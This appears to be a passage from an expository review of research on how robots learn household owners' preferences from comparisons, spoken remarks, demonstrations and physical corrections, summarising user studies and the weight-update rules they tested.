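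Pepper first caught the ball after an average of 19 attempts when taught with comparisons, versus 36 with star ratings, and it succeeded in 30% of all attempts rather than 18%. Several people who gave stars initially awarded five when the ball came close to the cup, but reserved five stars for catches once Pepper had made one. None of the people who made comparisons reported changing their strategy.

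The two groups' answers went to different learning algorithms, so the algorithms could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers replaced the people with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup. The algorithm for star ratings then succeeded more often, 25% of the time versus 19%. The advantage of comparisons therefore probably came from the people, who were better at comparing attempts than at rating them.

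Participants found neither method easier or more pleasant than the other. About two-thirds of each group thought they had made mistakes, and those making comparisons often said the two attempts looked too similar. The skill in the study also had an obvious goal, so the study shows that people can recognise which of two attempts came closer to success. That may be easier than deciding which of two successful trips with a mug they prefer.

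### Saying what should change

An owner who watches the mug pass close to the laptop may want to say "further from the laptop". In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) developed a way for robots to learn from such remarks. The person watches one trajectory and says how it should change. The robot treats the remark as a comparison, in which the person prefers an imagined trajectory further from the laptop to the one shown.

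The robot also learns from which feature the person chooses to mention. Someone who mentions the laptop could have asked for a faster trip instead, so the robot infers that moving away from the laptop would probably help more than speeding up. If the person only chooses between two routes, the robot can't tell which difference between them mattered most.

The robot needs examples of how words relate to movements before it can understand remarks. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of trajectories, along with sentences describing how the two differed, such as "move closer to the cube". In two simulated tasks, the network correctly matched new sentences to the direction of change 85% and 83% of the time, so the robot can misunderstand even a clear remark.

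Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each gave feedback 20 times with each method. Averaged across the survey questions, they rated remarks 23.9% higher than comparisons. People had to type their remarks, but they still spent 11.3% less time per question because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine people were satisfied with the time remarks took, compared with one for comparisons. But picking an option takes less thought than finding something to say, and eight people found comparisons convenient, while only six said the same of remarks.

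The experiment doesn't show how well remarks would do against well-chosen comparisons, because the robot selected its trajectories at random for both methods. The robot also couldn't handle remarks about objects missing from its training data. This is a serious limitation for a household robot, though newer language models should reduce it.

### How many comparisons will people answer?

The most discouraging evidence comes from people who could benefit greatly from a household robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how fast a robot helping to prepare a meal should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay.

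A complete set of comparisons would have required 153 answers. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes, by which time participants had given an average of 41 and were severely fatigued. A questionnaire on the same settings took about four minutes. Speaking or typing feedback in their own words took participants about six minutes, and they found it less demanding than the comparisons on every measure of workload.

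Shankar and colleagues used so many comparisons because people's preferences for single features don't always predict their preferences for combinations. A person may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet dislike a robot that is both fast and silent because it could startle them. A weighted sum of speed and silence would rate that robot highest. Comparing every pair avoids this mistake, but it required more comparisons than these participants could tolerate. A robot that chose its questions by information gain would need fewer, but the study didn't test one.

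People's tolerance also depends on how long each comparison takes. Participants in the FARPLS study who used the ordinary interface compared 115 pairs, including repeats, in an average of 22.5 minutes, or about 12 seconds per pair. The participants with paralysis took about 44 seconds per pair. The faster group still rated its boredom at 4.95 out of 7, and one person in the earlier interviews called the work "incredibly tedious" after labelling only 36 pairs. The extra help in FARPLS reduced the boredom rating to 4.19 but increased the average time to 31 minutes.

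In all of these studies, the researchers decided how many questions to ask or how long to continue, so the results don't show how many comparisons an owner would voluntarily answer at home. Six per task, as in the CRED study, seems more realistic than 100. If the robot has only a few settings that its owner already understands, such as its speed and how often it speaks, a short questionnaire may work better than comparisons.

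## What can people convey by demonstrating a task?

By demonstrating a task, the owner can show the robot the path, the height, the speed and the place where the mug should end up in about ten seconds, whereas a comparison only lets the owner choose between routes that the robot proposes. But the recording also includes every wobble and detour that the owner didn't intend, so the robot has to work out which parts of the movement to keep.

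### Storing the shape of a movement

The robot could simply replay the recording, but this fails as soon as someone moves the mug. Movement primitives avoid the problem by storing the shape of a motion separately from its start and end points. In the most widely used kind, the dynamic movement primitive, the robot's hand moves as if a spring were pulling it towards the goal:

acceleration = k × (goal − position) − d × velocity + learned push

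k sets the stiffness of the spring, and d damps the motion so that the hand settles at the goal without overshooting. These two terms alone would take the hand straight to the goal, and the learned push bends that motion into the demonstrated shape. The robot works out what push would have produced the position, velocity and acceleration at each moment of the demonstration. The push fades to zero by the end, so the hand still reaches the goal if the goal has moved.

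In an example from *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026), a person guides the robot's arm to a point 13 cm above a bucket of sand and names the bucket as the reference object. The robot stores the end point as "13 cm above the bucket" and locates the bucket by a printed marker. If someone moves the bucket, the end point moves with it. The person can also reuse the skill with a bucket of lime.

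A movement primitive captures where the owner wants the mug put down, along with its path and speed. It doesn't record that the path bends to avoid the laptop. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot will still swing around its old spot and may carry the coffee over the keyboard.

### Recovering the weights

The alternative is to use the demonstration to estimate the weights in the owner's reward function, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, compare the person's trajectory with the one the robot had planned:

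new weights = old weights + α × (features of the person's trajectory − features of the robot's plan)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one demonstration shifts the weights. Suppose the robot starts with the weights of the hurried owner from the first section and plans the direct route. The owner demonstrates the detour, which keeps the mug 30 cm further from the laptop and takes three seconds longer. With α at 0.002, the result is:

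| | Before the demonstration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Points per centimetre from the laptop | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Points per second | −0.5 | −0.494 |
| Score of the direct route | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Score of the detour | −3.7 | −1.2 |

One demonstration is enough to change which route the robot takes. The robot has learned to keep its distance from the laptop, so it can apply the preference wherever the laptop is. However, the update also made the robot slightly more tolerant of delay, because the owner's route took longer. The owner may have disliked the extra three seconds and accepted them only to protect the laptop.

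Avaei and colleagues reduce this kind of confusion by having the robot learn path and speed preferences separately. The robot also has objectives that teaching doesn't change, including keeping paths short and avoiding collisions.

The researchers compared their method with a movement primitive, using a single demonstration in which a person passed an obstacle on the near side, staying close to it and slowing down. In the original scene, the movement primitive reproduced both the path and the speed well. The researchers then created nine new scenes by moving the start, the goal or the obstacle. Their method passed on the near side every time and was the only one that still slowed down near the obstacle. The movement primitive followed the preferences inconsistently, even though the researchers had added obstacle avoidance to it.

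Learning weights also has drawbacks. The robot needed up to two minutes to compute a trajectory, while the movement primitive produced one instantly. A designer also has to choose the features in advance. Avaei and colleagues used height above the table, distance from the obstacle, which side of it the robot passes, and speed.

### Teaching a preference in seconds

Avaei and colleagues then tested the method at Delft University of Technology with 14 people, six of whom had used robot arms before. The robot had to carry tomatoes past an obstacle without hitting it. Participants spent about ten minutes getting used to the arm. The researchers told them which kinds of preference the robot could learn, and participants then chose their own. They demonstrated the path first, then demonstrated the speed by moving the arm along a straight line, so that they didn't have to think about both at once.

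Most participants were satisfied after one demonstration of the path, and most needed no further demonstrations when the researchers changed the scene. On average, they spent 16.5 seconds moving the robot before saying they were satisfied. One participant, who was strict about height, gave three rounds of feedback in the first scene.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants to teach the robot to pass on the near side, stay far from the obstacle and keep high above the table. The robot learned from four demonstrations in one scene. Participants then rated its path against two decoys, each of which violated one of these preferences. They clearly preferred the learned path, even though it was on average about 15 cm away from the one they had demonstrated. They apparently cared more about the side, distance and height, which the weights describe, than about the exact route.

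The conditions were favourable because participants knew in advance what the robot could learn. An owner who wanted a mug kept upright could not have taught the robot that with these four features. A strong preference for passing close to an obstacle could also outweigh the collision penalty, so that the planned path briefly touched the obstacle.

### Teaching a whole task

The robot in the Delft study could already plan a route from start to goal, so participants only had to teach their preferences. Moorman and colleagues asked people to teach the skills as well, and found that this was much harder.

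Forty-eight participants, whose average age was 26, taught a robot arm to set a table for two and to mix potting soil, with up to 40 minutes for each. Participants first listed the skills the robot would need, such as going to a fork or picking it up. They then guided the arm through each skill once, and the robot turned each demonstration into a movement primitive. Finally, they chained the skills into a recipe for each task. The table-setting tasks included personal preferences, with one diner wanting the fork to the right of the plate and the other to the left.

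All 48 participants could have the real robot replay what it had learned, and 12 of them had no other help. Another 12 also wore an augmented-reality headset that showed an animated robot performing the skill in the room. The headset could show the skill applied to up to four objects at once, so a participant who had taught scooping at the sand bucket could check whether it would work at the lime bucket. A third group of 12 received written advice from GPT-4o, and the last 12 had both the headset and the advice.

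Afterwards, the researchers tested the robot on two tasks that participants had known about while teaching, two new tasks that required the same skills, and the two known tasks with the objects moved. They scored the robot by the share of checkpoints it passed, such as closing the gripper on the fork and releasing it on the correct side of the plate.

| Help available | All tasks | Known tasks | New tasks | Known tasks, objects moved |
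|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the robot only | 19% | 33% | 18% | 6% |
| Replay and augmented reality | 32% | 43% | 28% | 25% |
| Replay and language-model advice | 31% | 46% | 32% | 16% |
| All three | 56% | 66% | 57% | 44% |

Across all tasks, the group with every kind of help did significantly better than each of the other groups. It also spent significantly longer teaching than the groups with only replay or only augmented reality.

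With replay alone, moving the objects cut the score from 33% to 6%, although movement primitives are designed to handle this change. One possible reason is that a skill taught without a reference object always ends at the same point in the room. A replay in the original layout looks fine, so the participant has no reason to suspect a mistake. The headset could reveal the problem by showing the skill applied to other objects.

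GPT-4o's useful advice was about the list of skills, which it compared with a list of its own. One participant had listed only "scoop material" and "pour material", and GPT-4o suggested making the move to the bucket a separate skill so that the robot could reuse it. Participants who used this advice more tended to have more successful robots, as did those who used the headset more, but both correlations were weak (0.13 and 0.21).

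GPT-4o also commented on individual demonstrations, based on images taken before and after each one and a plot of the arm's path. Use of this advice didn't correlate with the robot's performance, and the model sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there. Moorman and colleagues left the advice out of their final system, though a newer model might do better.

The augmented reality headset and the advice on skills seem to have worked well together because people could use the headset to test the advice. One participant said of the advice to split up actions, "I didn't trust it cause it didn't say why", but added that they could see why in augmented reality. The group with all three kinds of help also predicted the robot's performance more accurately than the group with replay alone.

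Even in the group with the best support, the robots failed at more than 40% of the checkpoints. This is better evidence about teaching skills than about teaching preferences, because a robot has to be able to grip a fork before it can put it on the left. If the robot already knew how to pick up cutlery, the owner would only have to show it where each piece goes.

### One movement or several steps

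Owners may also need to show a longer chore, such as unloading shopping. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to teach a robot to move a carton from a box to a shop shelf. The robot could only grip the carton from above while it was in the box but had to hold it from the side to shelve it, so the robot needed to set the carton down and pick it up again. Participants taught the task once as a single movement and once in steps they chose.

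Ten people did better with steps and five with a single movement, while one did equally well with both. The difference in average scores wasn't statistically significant. When people demonstrated everything in one go, they moved too close to other objects in 14% of trials and touched them in 19%, compared with 3% and 9% when they used steps. A robot that learns from such slips may infer that its owner doesn't mind near misses.

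Eight participants preferred to demonstrate a task in steps, six preferred a single movement and two liked both. One person who preferred steps liked being able to "save my work" after each successful step. But people's preferences didn't match how well they did with each method, so a robot should probably offer both and check the results before relying on the owner's choice.

### Hand, joystick or gesture

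In all of these studies, people moved the arm by hand, which researchers call kinesthetic teaching. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with joystick control and sensor-tracked hand gestures. Eight people gave 168 demonstrations of three tasks: putting a peg in a bowl, touching a measurement point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. The researchers then had the robot repeat each demonstration under the same conditions. The table shows how often the replay succeeded and how long the average demonstration took.

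| Task | Guiding the arm | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 88% (17 s) | 99% (26 s) | 93% (38 s) |
| Probe | 83% (20 s) | 80% (39 s) | 72% (42 s) |
| Cable | 58% (24 s) | 53% (65 s) | 49% (75 s) |

Guiding the arm was the fastest method for every task, and all eight participants considered it the easiest. Its average rating for mental demand was 1.7 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. The joystick worked best for the peg, which mainly required moving the gripper down from above. With only eight participants, the smaller differences in success could be due to chance.

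Most failures were handling errors, such as a slipping grip or a missed final step, and few came from misunderstanding the task. The device also affected the path. Joystick users had to move and turn the gripper in separate stages, so their movements were jerky and segmented, and gestures became messy when people tried to adjust the angle. A robot that copies these paths will also copy the flaws caused by the device, so a joystick may be adequate for showing where a mug goes but poor for showing how smoothly to carry it.

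Not everyone can guide the arm, because the owner must be able to reach the robot safely and be strong enough to move it. Two of the eight participants preferred gestures overall, and the joystick required the least physical effort.

### When the arm gets in the way

Even someone guiding the arm by hand can't always make the movement they want. A robot's joints turn only so far, and parts of the arm can collide with each other. If the arm reaches a limit halfway across the table, the person has to take another route, and the recording doesn't show that the limit forced the change.

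Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, gave novices a headset that warns them about these problems. Coloured arcs appear around a joint as it nears its limit, parts of the arm light up when they are about to collide, and a shape at the gripper shrinks as the arm loses freedom to move. The researchers divided 36 people equally into three groups. One group used the headset, another watched the robot replay their first three demonstrations, and the third did both. Everyone first taught the robot to insert a block into a hole with this help, then taught it to pour a drink without any.

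| | Replay only | Headset only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations, block (with help) | 78% | 86% | 94% |
| Successful demonstrations, pouring (no help) | 49% | 83% | 82% |
| Average time per pouring demonstration | 20 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Robots that then poured successfully | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The headset's benefits therefore lasted after people took it off, at least for the rest of a one-hour session. What they had learned is less clear. While pouring, the groups kept the joints about equally far from their limits, and the replay-only group kept the arm further from colliding with itself than the headset-only group did. Participants who had used the headset described moving the lower joints first or adjusting one joint at a time, so they may have learned a generally better way to handle the arm.

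Speed is especially hard to demonstrate. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), another Delft study, ten people aged 23 to 28 taught a robot to pick up an object without stopping. Nearly all succeeded, but the first task took an average of 19 rounds of corrections, and non-experts were unable or unwilling to give fast demonstrations. A slow demonstration may mean that the owner wants a slow robot, or only that the arm was awkward to move. Hertel and colleagues found that smoothness can mislead the robot in the same way.

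### Do people become better teachers?

Most people get better at demonstrating tasks with practice. In *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions* (Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2024), 28 people with no experience of teaching robots guided the arm of a humanoid robot, Pepper, through cleaning tasks. Each person came for five sessions of four tasks, such as wiping marks off a whiteboard. No experimenter was in the room, and nobody told participants how to improve.

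Aliasghari's thesis, *Enhancing Social Learning in Humanoid Robots Taught by Non-Expert Human Teachers*, also reports that most participants became significantly faster and more successful. Later sessions took them less effort. But some did well from the start, and others remained poor teachers throughout. Pepper only appeared to learn, so the study measured how well people moved the arm, not what a robot could have learned from them.

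Training can help people improve faster at teaching robots. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, ran two experiments with 32 people each, one on a simulated arm and one on a small real arm. Participants taught the robot to reach a target from anywhere in its workspace. The software chose a series of positions, and at each one the participant showed which way the arm should move and how strongly or how far. Half the participants then saw an arrow for the correct action next to an arrow for their own.

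After eight rounds with the arrows, the error in what the robot learned had fallen by 69% in the simulation and 88% on the real arm. People without arrows improved little or not at all. They tended to adjust the direction of their movements but not the size. When the trained participants taught a different skill without arrows, their error was still 50% lower than before training in the simulation and 77% lower on the real arm. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (Aoyama and Howard, 2021) that people retained little of their improvement.

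The arrows require software that already has the right answer. This is possible when the task is to reach a target, but not when it depends on how far an owner wants the mug to stay from the laptop. Training can therefore help people move the arm as they intend, but it can't correct them about what they want.

### What shows in a demonstration

Placements are probably the easiest preferences to demonstrate. The robot can store "left of the plate" as an end point relative to the plate, so an unsteady hand on the way there makes no difference. People can also demonstrate paths well if the robot represents them by features such as distance and side, as in the Delft study.

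A demonstration always shows the steps in some order, but that order may be accidental. Someone who puts out the plates before the glasses may not care which comes first, and a single demonstration can't show whether they do. A second demonstration in a different order would show that they don't.

A demonstration doesn't show the owner's reasons. Avaei and colleagues describe a person who passes an obstacle on the near side because there is a wall on the far side that the robot doesn't know about. The robot learns to prefer the near side and will also choose it in a room with no wall, where the person might prefer the far side.

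A demonstration shows a person's priorities no better than a choice between two routes does. If an owner takes a detour to keep farther from an object, the robot can infer that the extra distance was worth the extra time, but not how much more time the owner would have accepted. The robot also can't tell whether the owner neglected a feature or doesn't care about it.

Demonstrations also hide limits, for a similar reason. An owner who carries the mug 40 cm from the laptop may want as much distance as possible, or may be happy with anything over 20 cm. To demonstrate the limit, the owner would have to carry the mug as close to the laptop as they could tolerate, which few people would think to do. The owner is more likely to reveal the limit by pushing the robot's arm away when it comes too close.

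## What can people convey by correcting the robot?

An owner who pushes the robot's arm away when the mug it is carrying is 12 cm from the laptop shows that 12 cm is too close. The mug is probably far enough away when they let go. Correcting the robot takes less effort than demonstrating the whole trip, because the owner only has to change the part that went wrong. But a push moves the whole arm, so it often changes more than the owner intended. Owners who correct the robot by speaking can name the one thing that is wrong, but they rarely say by how much.

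### From a push to a preference

Most robots that work close to people treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. If the robot were carrying a mug over a laptop, its owner would have to hold the arm to one side until it was past the laptop, and do the same on the next trip.

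Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. The robot first works out which path the person probably wanted. It shifts the planned path in the direction of the push, bends the neighbouring parts to match, and keeps the start and end where they were. It then compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights by the rule that Avaei and colleagues used for demonstrations, where α is the learning rate:

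θ ← θ + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

When a person pushes the robot, it can update its weights while still carrying the mug and replan the rest of the trip. In one simulation, a robot learned to avoid a laptop after four pushes. A robot that bent its path in the same way but did not update its weights needed more pushes.

Losey and colleagues then tested the rule with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup and made one mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to correct the robot with as little contact as possible. Everyone tried both a robot that learned and one that used only impedance control.

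People pushed the learning robot significantly less hard and for less time than the robot that couldn't learn, and it kept closer to the intended behaviour. On average, they rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. However, they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push, "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode". It's unsurprising that the learning robot did better, but the study also shows that ordinary pushes contain enough information to learn from within a 15-second task.

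### What the owner didn't mean to change

Suppose the robot keeps track of the mug's distance from the laptop and how upright it is, with a weight of 1.0 on each. The designer has scaled the two features so that changes in them are comparable. The owner shoves the arm away from the laptop, which also twists the gripper. The push adds 1.0 to laptop distance but lowers uprightness by 0.4. With α at 0.5, the weights change as follows:

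| | Laptop distance | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change in the feature | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Weight after the full update | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight after updating one feature | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The full update correctly teaches the robot to give the laptop higher priority, but it also teaches the robot to give lower priority to avoiding spills. Five pushes like this one would reduce the weight on keeping the mug upright to zero, although the owner never wanted the mug tilted.

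Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second rule, which updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. It assumes that people try to fix one thing at a time and that the largest change is the one they meant. The result depends heavily on how the designer scales the features. If the same tilt counted as 1.2 instead of 0.4, the robot would lower the weight on uprightness by 0.6 and learn nothing about the laptop.

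Twelve people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, compared the two rules. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which features the robot could learn and which rule it was using.

When both the height and the angle were wrong, the one-feature rule brought the weights closer to the intended ones than the full update did. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule was better at preserving the correct angle but learned the height less accurately. One possible reason is that people sometimes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and at those moments the rule ignored the change in height.

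In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with the one-feature rule, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. But they pushed about as hard and as long with both rules, and didn't feel significantly more successful with either. Losey and colleagues expect most real tasks to need several corrections, which would favour the one-feature rule. A household robot can't check this in advance, since it has no way to tell how many of its weights are wrong.

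### Pushes that only make sense together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make one thing worse to fix another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong side of a table. The owner can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves that arm the right way but squeezes or stretches the bag, and a push on the other arm then restores the bag's shape. A robot that learns from each push separately may infer from the first one that the owner doesn't mind if the groceries are crushed.

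The robot could wait until the end and learn from the final path, but then it couldn't use the corrections during the task. The final path would also still include the moments when the bag was out of shape. Li and colleagues instead have the robot judge the whole series. For each set of weights the owner might have, it calculates:

evidence = total score of the paths after each push − γ × total effort

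The total gives more weight to recent pushes, and γ sets how much the effort counts. The robot then compares the result with the best that someone with those weights could have achieved with the same number of pushes. The push that restored the bag's shape is evidence that the owner cares about the groceries, because otherwise it would have been wasted effort.

Nine people corrected two real robot arms carrying a bag, five times each. The researchers told them which preference to convey, and the robot had to pick it out from three candidates. The robot was right 82% of the time when it considered the whole series of pushes and 53% when it considered only the final path. When it treated each push separately, it was right 31% of the time, no better than the 33% expected from guessing.

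The whole series of corrections matters less when people can fix everything. In an online simulation with 15 participants, when there was only one robot to correct, the final path was about as informative as the series. The method also works better with a short list of candidate preferences, because the robot has to work out the best series of pushes for each candidate in advance.

### When the robot has no feature for the complaint

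All of these rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the owner wants to change. Suppose its only feature is the mug's distance from the laptop, and the owner twists the gripper to straighten the mug. If the twist also moves the mug a little further from the laptop, the robot will interpret the correction as a preference for more distance, because it has no feature for the mug's angle.

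Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain each push. They use β, which in the noisily rational model measures how reliably people's actions reveal their preferences. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

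estimated β = constant / (strength of the push² − strength of the gentlest push²)

Suppose the owner pushes the arm directly away from the laptop with a strength of 10, when 9.5 would have been enough. The difference between the squares is 9.75. The owner then twists the gripper with a strength of 10, when a push of 3 would have moved the mug equally far from the laptop. The difference is now 91, so the estimated β is about a ninth as large. The owner put a lot of effort into a motion that barely affects the mug's distance from the laptop, which suggests they were trying to change something else.

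The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the push. It bases this conversion on pushes that Bobu and colleagues had recorded from people whose aims the researchers knew. The lower the probability, the more the robot scales down the update. If the probability is 10%, an update that would have added 0.5 to the laptop weight adds about 0.05.

Twelve people aged 18 to 30, ten with technical backgrounds, tested this on a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. For each fault, they corrected one robot that had the relevant feature and one that didn't. The researchers compared the method with a version that treated every push as equally reliable.

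When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the intended behaviour, and its weights changed less erratically. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference, so the extra caution didn't noticeably slow its learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They didn't rate the robot as better at the task, which makes sense because ignoring a push about the cup's angle doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

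The method fails when a known feature happens to fit the correction. In a separate test with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. This could easily happen at home, since a laptop in use is usually right in front of its owner.

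The robot also can't distinguish a push about a missing feature from a clumsy push about a known one. In either case, it could ignore the push or stop and ask what the owner meant. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) suggests that people could also correct the robot by changing its surroundings. If the owner moves the laptop instead of the arm, the mug's angle stays the same, so the robot has less reason to think the angle was the problem.

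### Saying what matters

The owner can also supply a missing feature by naming it. FLEX, the system described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after each remark. It makes up to three kinds of edit, in the order shown in the table. The error rates come from 105 trials of each kind of edit in simple simulated scenes.

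| Edit | Example after "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing feature | Add distance from the laptop | 8.6% |
| Generalise a feature | Widen "laptop" to "electronics" | 5.7% |
| Remove an irrelevant feature | Drop distance from the bowl | 3.8% |

To add a feature, the language model first checks whether the existing ones explain the remark. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. To generalise, it works out the purpose of the remark and looks for other objects that purpose applies to. It then goes through each feature on the list and removes those that no longer seem relevant.

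If the errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. The complete system did better than this suggests, with average scores from 0.91 to 1.00 in seven kinds of scenario, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible route and 1 the best. A version that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Another version, in which the language model rewrote the whole list in one go, scored between 0.64 and 0.99. The model was GPT-4o, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

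Removing features matters because people sometimes mislead the robot. In one planned sequence of remarks, the user tells the robot to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking this is important. When the bowl is later next to the laptop, the robot tries both to approach the bowl and to avoid the laptop. The user says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX drops it from the list. Later, a phone lies next to the laptop, and the robot avoids the phone only because it avoids the laptop. The user has no reason to complain until someone takes the laptop away and the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

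Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, tried FLEX and two simpler systems. One simpler system could only add features, and the other started with a long list of features and could only remove them. Participants used each system for a different task: carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. They watched the robot's current path and the intended path in a simulation, then typed a correction. Each task had five rounds, and the objects on the table changed between rounds.

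Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the system that only added features on how well it did the task, understood what they wanted and avoided disturbing behaviour that was already right. They rated it significantly higher than the system that only removed features on just one of these, understanding what they wanted. The three systems didn't differ significantly in ease of use.

The researchers then combined participants' remarks with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm. FLEX had learned the intended preference in all three tasks by the end of the five rounds. This is good evidence that even people new to robots can tell a robot in their own words which features matter, but weaker evidence that they can teach a complete preference, because the experts' demonstrations supplied the weights. FLEX also ignores any information about weights in the remarks, so it would learn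 nothing new from "even further from the laptop" if laptop distance was already on its list.

The preferences in the study were also ones that most people share. A language model can easily predict that someone who protects a laptop from coffee would also protect a phone. It is less likely to predict that an owner wants the mug kept away from a worthless postcard, or that they don't care about the old phone in the drawer, in which case generalising to all electronics would be a mistake. The simulated objects also came with written labels such as "electronic", which a robot at home would have to infer.

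### Correcting where things go

*Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) studied spoken corrections of a robot's packing. The 12 participants were aged 19 to 40 and had moderate experience of robots. A robot arm placed an object in a container that already held two others, and the participant then corrected the placement. The three tasks were protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing the objects tightly or loosely, and grouping objects that belonged together.

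Each participant corrected the robot in two ways. In one, they stopped it with a raised palm and talked to a human expert, who steered the arm by remote control until the participant was satisfied. In the other, they gave a voice agent a single instruction, such as "3 cm from the fragile object". The agent interpreted instructions by matching keywords, not with a language model, and participants had a card listing the commands it accepted.

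The robot stored each correction as a direction and distance from the other objects. The researchers then rearranged those objects and had the robot place the third object again without help. They scored each placement from 0 to 1 and counted the two methods as equivalent if their average scores were reliably within 0.10 of each other.

| Task | Right after the correction | After the rearrangement |
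|---|---|---|
| Protection | Equivalence not shown | No significant change with either method |
| Compactness | Equivalent | Better with both methods |
| Grouping | Equivalent | Worse with the voice agent, no significant change with the expert |

People used significantly fewer words with the voice agent than with the expert for protection and grouping, and longer instructions weren't associated with better packing. Eight of the 12 found it equally easy to express what they wanted with either method. Five considered the expert more reliable, three chose the voice agent, and four saw no difference.

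The drop in grouping shows how a robot can carry out a correction properly and still store the wrong thing. The grouping score depends on how much closer an object is to its partner than to an unrelated object. An object 5 cm from its partner and 15 cm from the unrelated object scores 0.75. If the researchers then move the unrelated object so that the stored position is 5 cm from both, the robot still keeps the distance it learned, but the score falls to 0.5 and the pair no longer looks grouped. Kotapati and colleagues suggest that the robot should store the relationship itself, in this case that the two objects belong together.

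The compactness result is harder to interpret because the score is based on the area of the triangle formed by the three objects. Three objects in a straight line would score perfectly, however far apart they were, and someone who asked for loose packing and got it would usually score worse. The equivalence between the expert and the voice agent is therefore weak evidence of whether participants got the packing they wanted. Because the voice agent accepted only a fixed set of commands, the study also doesn't show how well a current language model would handle corrections in people's own words.

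### Combining pushes and remarks

A push shows where on the route the problem is, which way the mug should move and roughly how far. An owner would find it hard to describe all this while the mug is moving. But the update rule doesn't store how far the mug was from the laptop when the owner pushed or let go. It only increases the weight on laptop distance, by an amount that depends on α. Next time, the robot may keep the mug 60 cm from the laptop when 25 cm would have been fine. A cut-off in the feature would prevent this, but the robot would then need to learn the cut-off as well.

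Pushes convey speed poorly. Losey and colleagues note that their method can't learn preferences about timing. An owner who holds the arm back to slow it down might unintentionally change the robot's weights for height or tilt. The owner could say "slower" instead, and speech also suits people who can't reach or move the arm.

Owners can also give their reason in a remark, which helps the robot work out where else the correction applies. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" suggests that the mug should stay away from the phone too, which the robot couldn't learn from a push away from the laptop. But the remark doesn't specify how large the change should be, and neither does a comment like "further from the laptop" on a trajectory the owner has just watched.

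Since each kind of correction supplies what the other lacks, a robot can learn more from both together. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | push, remark) ∝ P(push | θ) × P(remark | push, θ) × P(θ)

The robot updates its belief as it does for comparisons, except that it multiplies its prior belief by two probabilities, one for the push and one for the remark about it. A language model helps estimate the probability of the remark.

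For example, the push that moved the mug away from the laptop and tilted it might have two equally likely explanations. The owner may want the mug farther from the laptop or held at a different angle. If the owner says "watch the laptop" while pushing, and this remark is nine times as likely under the first explanation, the probability of that explanation rises from 50% to 90%. The robot can then use the push to estimate how much more distance the owner wants, and treat the tilt as an accident.

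## What can people convey by writing rules?

A remark like "watch the laptop" helps the robot interpret a push, but the robot still has to infer how to behave on the next trip. A rule such as "if the laptop is open, carry drinks round the far side of the table" leaves the robot much less to infer, but the owner has to know in advance what they want and write a rule that expresses it correctly.

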